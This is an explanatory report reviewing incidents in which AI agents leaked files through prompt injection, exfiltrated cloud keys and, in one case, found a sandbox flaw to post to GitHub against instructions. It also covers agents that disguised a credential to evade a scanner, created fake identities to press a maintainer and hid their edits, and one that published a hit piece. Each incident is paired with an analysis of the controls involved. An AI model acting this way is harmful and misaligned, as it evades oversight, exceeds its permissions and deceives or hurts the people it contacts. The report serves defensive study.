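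A check for truth would be the easiest to add to a benchmark, because the harness already has the test result and could compare it with a claim such as "the test now passes". Checking a claim that users can download the fix would also require a release record. Timing can be tested where somebody has set a date, for example when a company wants no public comment on a security bug before the fix is out. Tone would need ratings from people who use the tracker, since a joke that suits a project's regulars may offend someone reporting their first bug.

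## Case reports from deployed and tested agents

The experiments rarely scored the content of agents' messages, but people who receive such messages have begun to write about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and a British government institute have also published accounts of agents that sent files, code or posts where they shouldn't have. Most of these accounts are detailed enough to show which control was in place, whether it worked and what would have changed the outcome.

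### Files that left through an approved domain

Claude Cowork, an office agent that runs code in a virtual machine, had api.anthropic.com on its egress allowlist because it needs to call Anthropic's servers to work. An outside party reported a leak to Anthropic, and in May 2026 the company described how this one entry was enough to allow it.

A file in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key, a credential that identifies the account a request belongs to. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with that key. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.

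The virtual machine worked as intended, and the allowlist worked as Anthropic had written it. But a hostname identifies a server, not what the server will do with a request. The server at api.anthropic.com both passes prompts to a model and stores files, for every customer. Uploads to the user's account and to the attacker's account go to the same hostname, so a rule that checks only the hostname cannot distinguish them. An allowlist entry therefore permits everything that anyone with an account can do at that host.

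Anthropic's fix checks whose account a request uses. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. It also blocks headers that would let the server fetch material from elsewhere. The servers couldn't make this check because they can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers' software.

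A clean environment would not have helped, because Cowork already kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and the harmful credential came in with a file. The new proxy acts more like a credential broker that accepts one token and refuses all others. This is practical for a company's own service, where each session has one correct token, but an allowlist that also includes a code-hosting site would need a separate check for that site. The proxy's position may also be a weakness, because a program that took full control of the guest system could presumably interfere with the proxy, although the hypervisor would still contain the program.

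### A harmful prompt that an employee pasted

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic ran a controlled exercise against the company's own staff. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was ordinary set-up work, but one step asked Claude to read the file that holds Amazon cloud keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic tried the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the keys 24 times. The 95% interval for the success rate is roughly 80% to 99%, but it applies only to this prompt, which its author had designed to work.

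Many defences against planted instructions work by detecting a mismatch between the planted text and what the user wants. Here the text was the user's request, so there was no mismatch. *Ajar* found the same weakness in auto mode. Anthropic argues that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. Some contractors would probably have asked why a set-up script needed the keys, but a company can't rely on that.

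A file limit doesn't depend on intent. If the sandbox denies access to the folder with the cloud keys, Claude can't send them. An egress limit would also have stopped the upload if the attacker's address was not on the allowlist. Anthropic concludes that only limits of this kind work in such a case.

The limits have to be stricter than Claude Code's defaults, however, which let the user approve new domains. An employee who has just agreed to run a stranger's prompt might well approve one. The file limit is safer here than the network limit, because it doesn't depend on the employee's judgment and still works if the attacker has an account at an approved host. In the Cowork case, the network limit was safer, because the stolen files were in the folder the agent had to work on, and a file limit could not protect them without also interfering with the work.

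The prompt was still dangerous after the exercise. When Anthropic's staff shared it on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic then added a marker string to the discussion to detect whether any agent picked up the prompt.

### A result posted to GitHub

An agent can also send a correct and useful message to the wrong audience. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for a very long time. OpenAI tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significant improvement.

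OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them as a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox should have blocked the attempt, but after about an hour the model found a flaw in it and opened the pull request. Earlier models had stopped trying at that step.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record submissions cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. Deleting or closing a public post doesn't undo the disclosure, so a monitor has to hold this kind of post before it goes public.

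OpenAI had a written instruction and a network block against the post, but neither stopped it. The post was not an attack, because an agent that enters a contest should normally follow the contest's rules. A sandbox without the flaw would have blocked it. Withholding GitHub logins from the agent would have made posting harder, but an agent that can reach GitHub may be able to create its own account.

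OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because a series of acceptable steps can have an unacceptable result. The monitor can stop the session until the user has looked at it. In another session, the model had disguised a credential to get past a scanner that checked actions one at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

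One of those minor actions is a good example of ambient authority. The model noticed that a resource was missing and began logging in to other machines that belonged to the same employee, without a good reason. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. Whatever blocked those attempts did not keep the agent from using its owner's other machines, even though its task didn't call for them.

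### Tests with an open network or a missing boundary

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately allows internet access in some of its tests. Its August 2026 *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, but they could download tools from the internet. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do without them.

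In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organizations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

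No agent tried to break out of a virtual machine. The virtual machines couldn't have prevented the messages, because the network was open. A clean environment would have made little difference either, since the agent created the accounts it needed.

An egress allowlist could have stopped the messages, but a list of domains might have been too broad. The institute might well have allowed GitHub, because developers download many tools from it, and GitHub also accepts posts. A rule that allowed reading from GitHub but not writing to it would have blocked the fake accounts and the proposed code. A short allowlist would probably have blocked the online file-transfer service that the agent also used to contact people.

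AISI noticed the activity on July 28, three days after it began, because its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. The team stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during an evaluation.

Nobody had told the agents whether they could deceive people. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt made the intended solution look impossible, but agents also misbehaved when the prompt was correct. AISI is not certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought they were part of a fictional test.

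AISI knew that its network was open, but in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed misconfigured evaluations that lacked a boundary the testers had assumed was in place. That same month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* describes the revelations at the two companies as sandbox breakouts and agents reaching the open internet to act maliciously during tests. The conditional guarantee fails when a boundary is missing, but testers can easily detect a missing boundary by trying a forbidden connection from inside the environment before the run.

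A boundary can also be missing only briefly. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a repository's code run before the user agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now processes the project's settings only after the user agrees.

### Unwelcome posts and emails

Some agents have caused trouble without getting past any control. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that an agent published a blog post about him after he rejected its code in February 2026. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library that requires a human who understands the changes to take part in any contribution of new code. In the post, the agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as facts.

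According to the agent's own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, published the post on its website with ordinary Git commands, and linked to the post in a comment on the closed pull request. It already had the access it needed for all of these steps.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's explanation. The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. The operator had told it to blog frequently about its work and didn't review the post before it appeared. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file contained a rule against being unpleasant and leaking private information, but it also encouraged strong opinions and not backing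 down.

In some respects this was a careful set-up. The agent was a separate principal with its own accounts, and the sandbox kept it away from the operator's data. But these controls did not protect Shambaugh, whom the agent reached through a channel it was supposed to use. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* argues that an agent that can email real people or post on their websites "isn't sandboxed anymore". That is too strong for the operator's files, which the sandbox did protect, but it is right that the sandbox did not protect other people.

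A rule about private data would probably have missed much of the post, since Shambaugh's contributions were public. The harness could have held any post that named a person until the operator had read it. That might have worked with a different operator, but one who tells an agent not to ask may also approve its drafts with little scrutiny. Without the blog, the agent could still have made the same accusations in GitHub comments, though to fewer readers.

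Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. The agent later published an apology but left the original post up.

Nobody can verify the operator's story, so it isn't certain that the agent acted by itself. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. The sandbox's ability to stop the post would be the same in the first two cases, although who is to blame would differ a great deal.

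The messages from AI Village were much friendlier. In this public project, the organizers give a group of agents a goal and let them pursue it almost entirely by themselves. The goal for December 22–26, 2025 was to do random acts of kindness. *Do random acts of kindness!* (AI Digest, 2025) reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails of appreciation to developers and educators, and received complaints from the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) shows the email that Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, received on Christmas Day, thanking him for decades of work. Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry.

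A check on the wording of each email would probably have passed them all. The agents worked for 19 hours, so even 200 emails would be more than ten an hour. A cap on messages to strangers would have reduced the number but might still have allowed the email to Pike. Restricting such emails to people who had agreed to receive them would have prevented it, and after the complaints the agents began prototyping an opt-in system.

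Operators may write careful rules for an agent without restricting whom it can contact. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduces an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous Claude agent with a server, a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The email listed three rules. They covered borrowing the operator's identity, forging documents or defeating identity checks, and claiming to be human, but none restricted whom the agent could write to. The email is the only evidence for this set-up, and a person could have written it.

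### How often such failures happen

A single case report can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. The expected number of reports is N × p × q, where N is the number of sessions, p is the share of sessions in which a certain failure occurs, and q is the share of those failures that somebody notices and publishes. For example, five reports from a million sessions would be consistent with a failure rate of five in a million if every failure is published, or 0.5% if only one in a thousand is.

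The value of q also depends on the kind of failure. A maintainer who finds a hostile post about himself is likely to write about it. As Anthropic points out, a leak through an approved channel may appear in the log only as a successful, authorized request, so there may be no sign of it to find. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent public quarrels relative to quiet leaks.

AISI did publish the number of runs, so rates can be calculated. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) involved unsanctioned actions, and none of the other 44 runs did. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. The open network and missing filters were also unusual, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

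Disclosure is also selective. Companies decide which incidents to describe and when, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts mostly present a problem together with its fix. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, so for now outsiders depend largely on its own report, although it plans an independent review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of agents with their own email accounts and virtual machines, also states that there is limited evidence about which failures emerge in practice.

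### The controls in each case

| Case | Control in place | Did it hold? | Effect | What would have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files from Cowork | Virtual machine and domain allowlist | Yes | Files reached an attacker's account | Checking whose account a request uses |
| Pasted prompt | Defences based on the user's intent | No | Claude sent out cloud keys in 24 of 25 runs | A file limit on the keys, or a strict egress limit |
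| GitHub post | Written instruction and network block | No | Outsiders read and used an internal result | A sandbox without the flaw |
| UK test runs | Virtual machine with an open network | Yes | Fake identities pressed a maintainer, who refused | Read-only access to a short list of sites |
| Misconfigured evaluations | A boundary that the testers assumed | It was absent | Agents acted outside the test | Trying a forbidden connection before the run |
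| matplotlib post | Virtual machine and separate accounts | Yes | A public attack on a maintainer | An operator who read posts about people before release |
| AI Village emails | No known limit on recipients | Not applicable | Hundreds of unsolicited emails | A list of people who had opted in |
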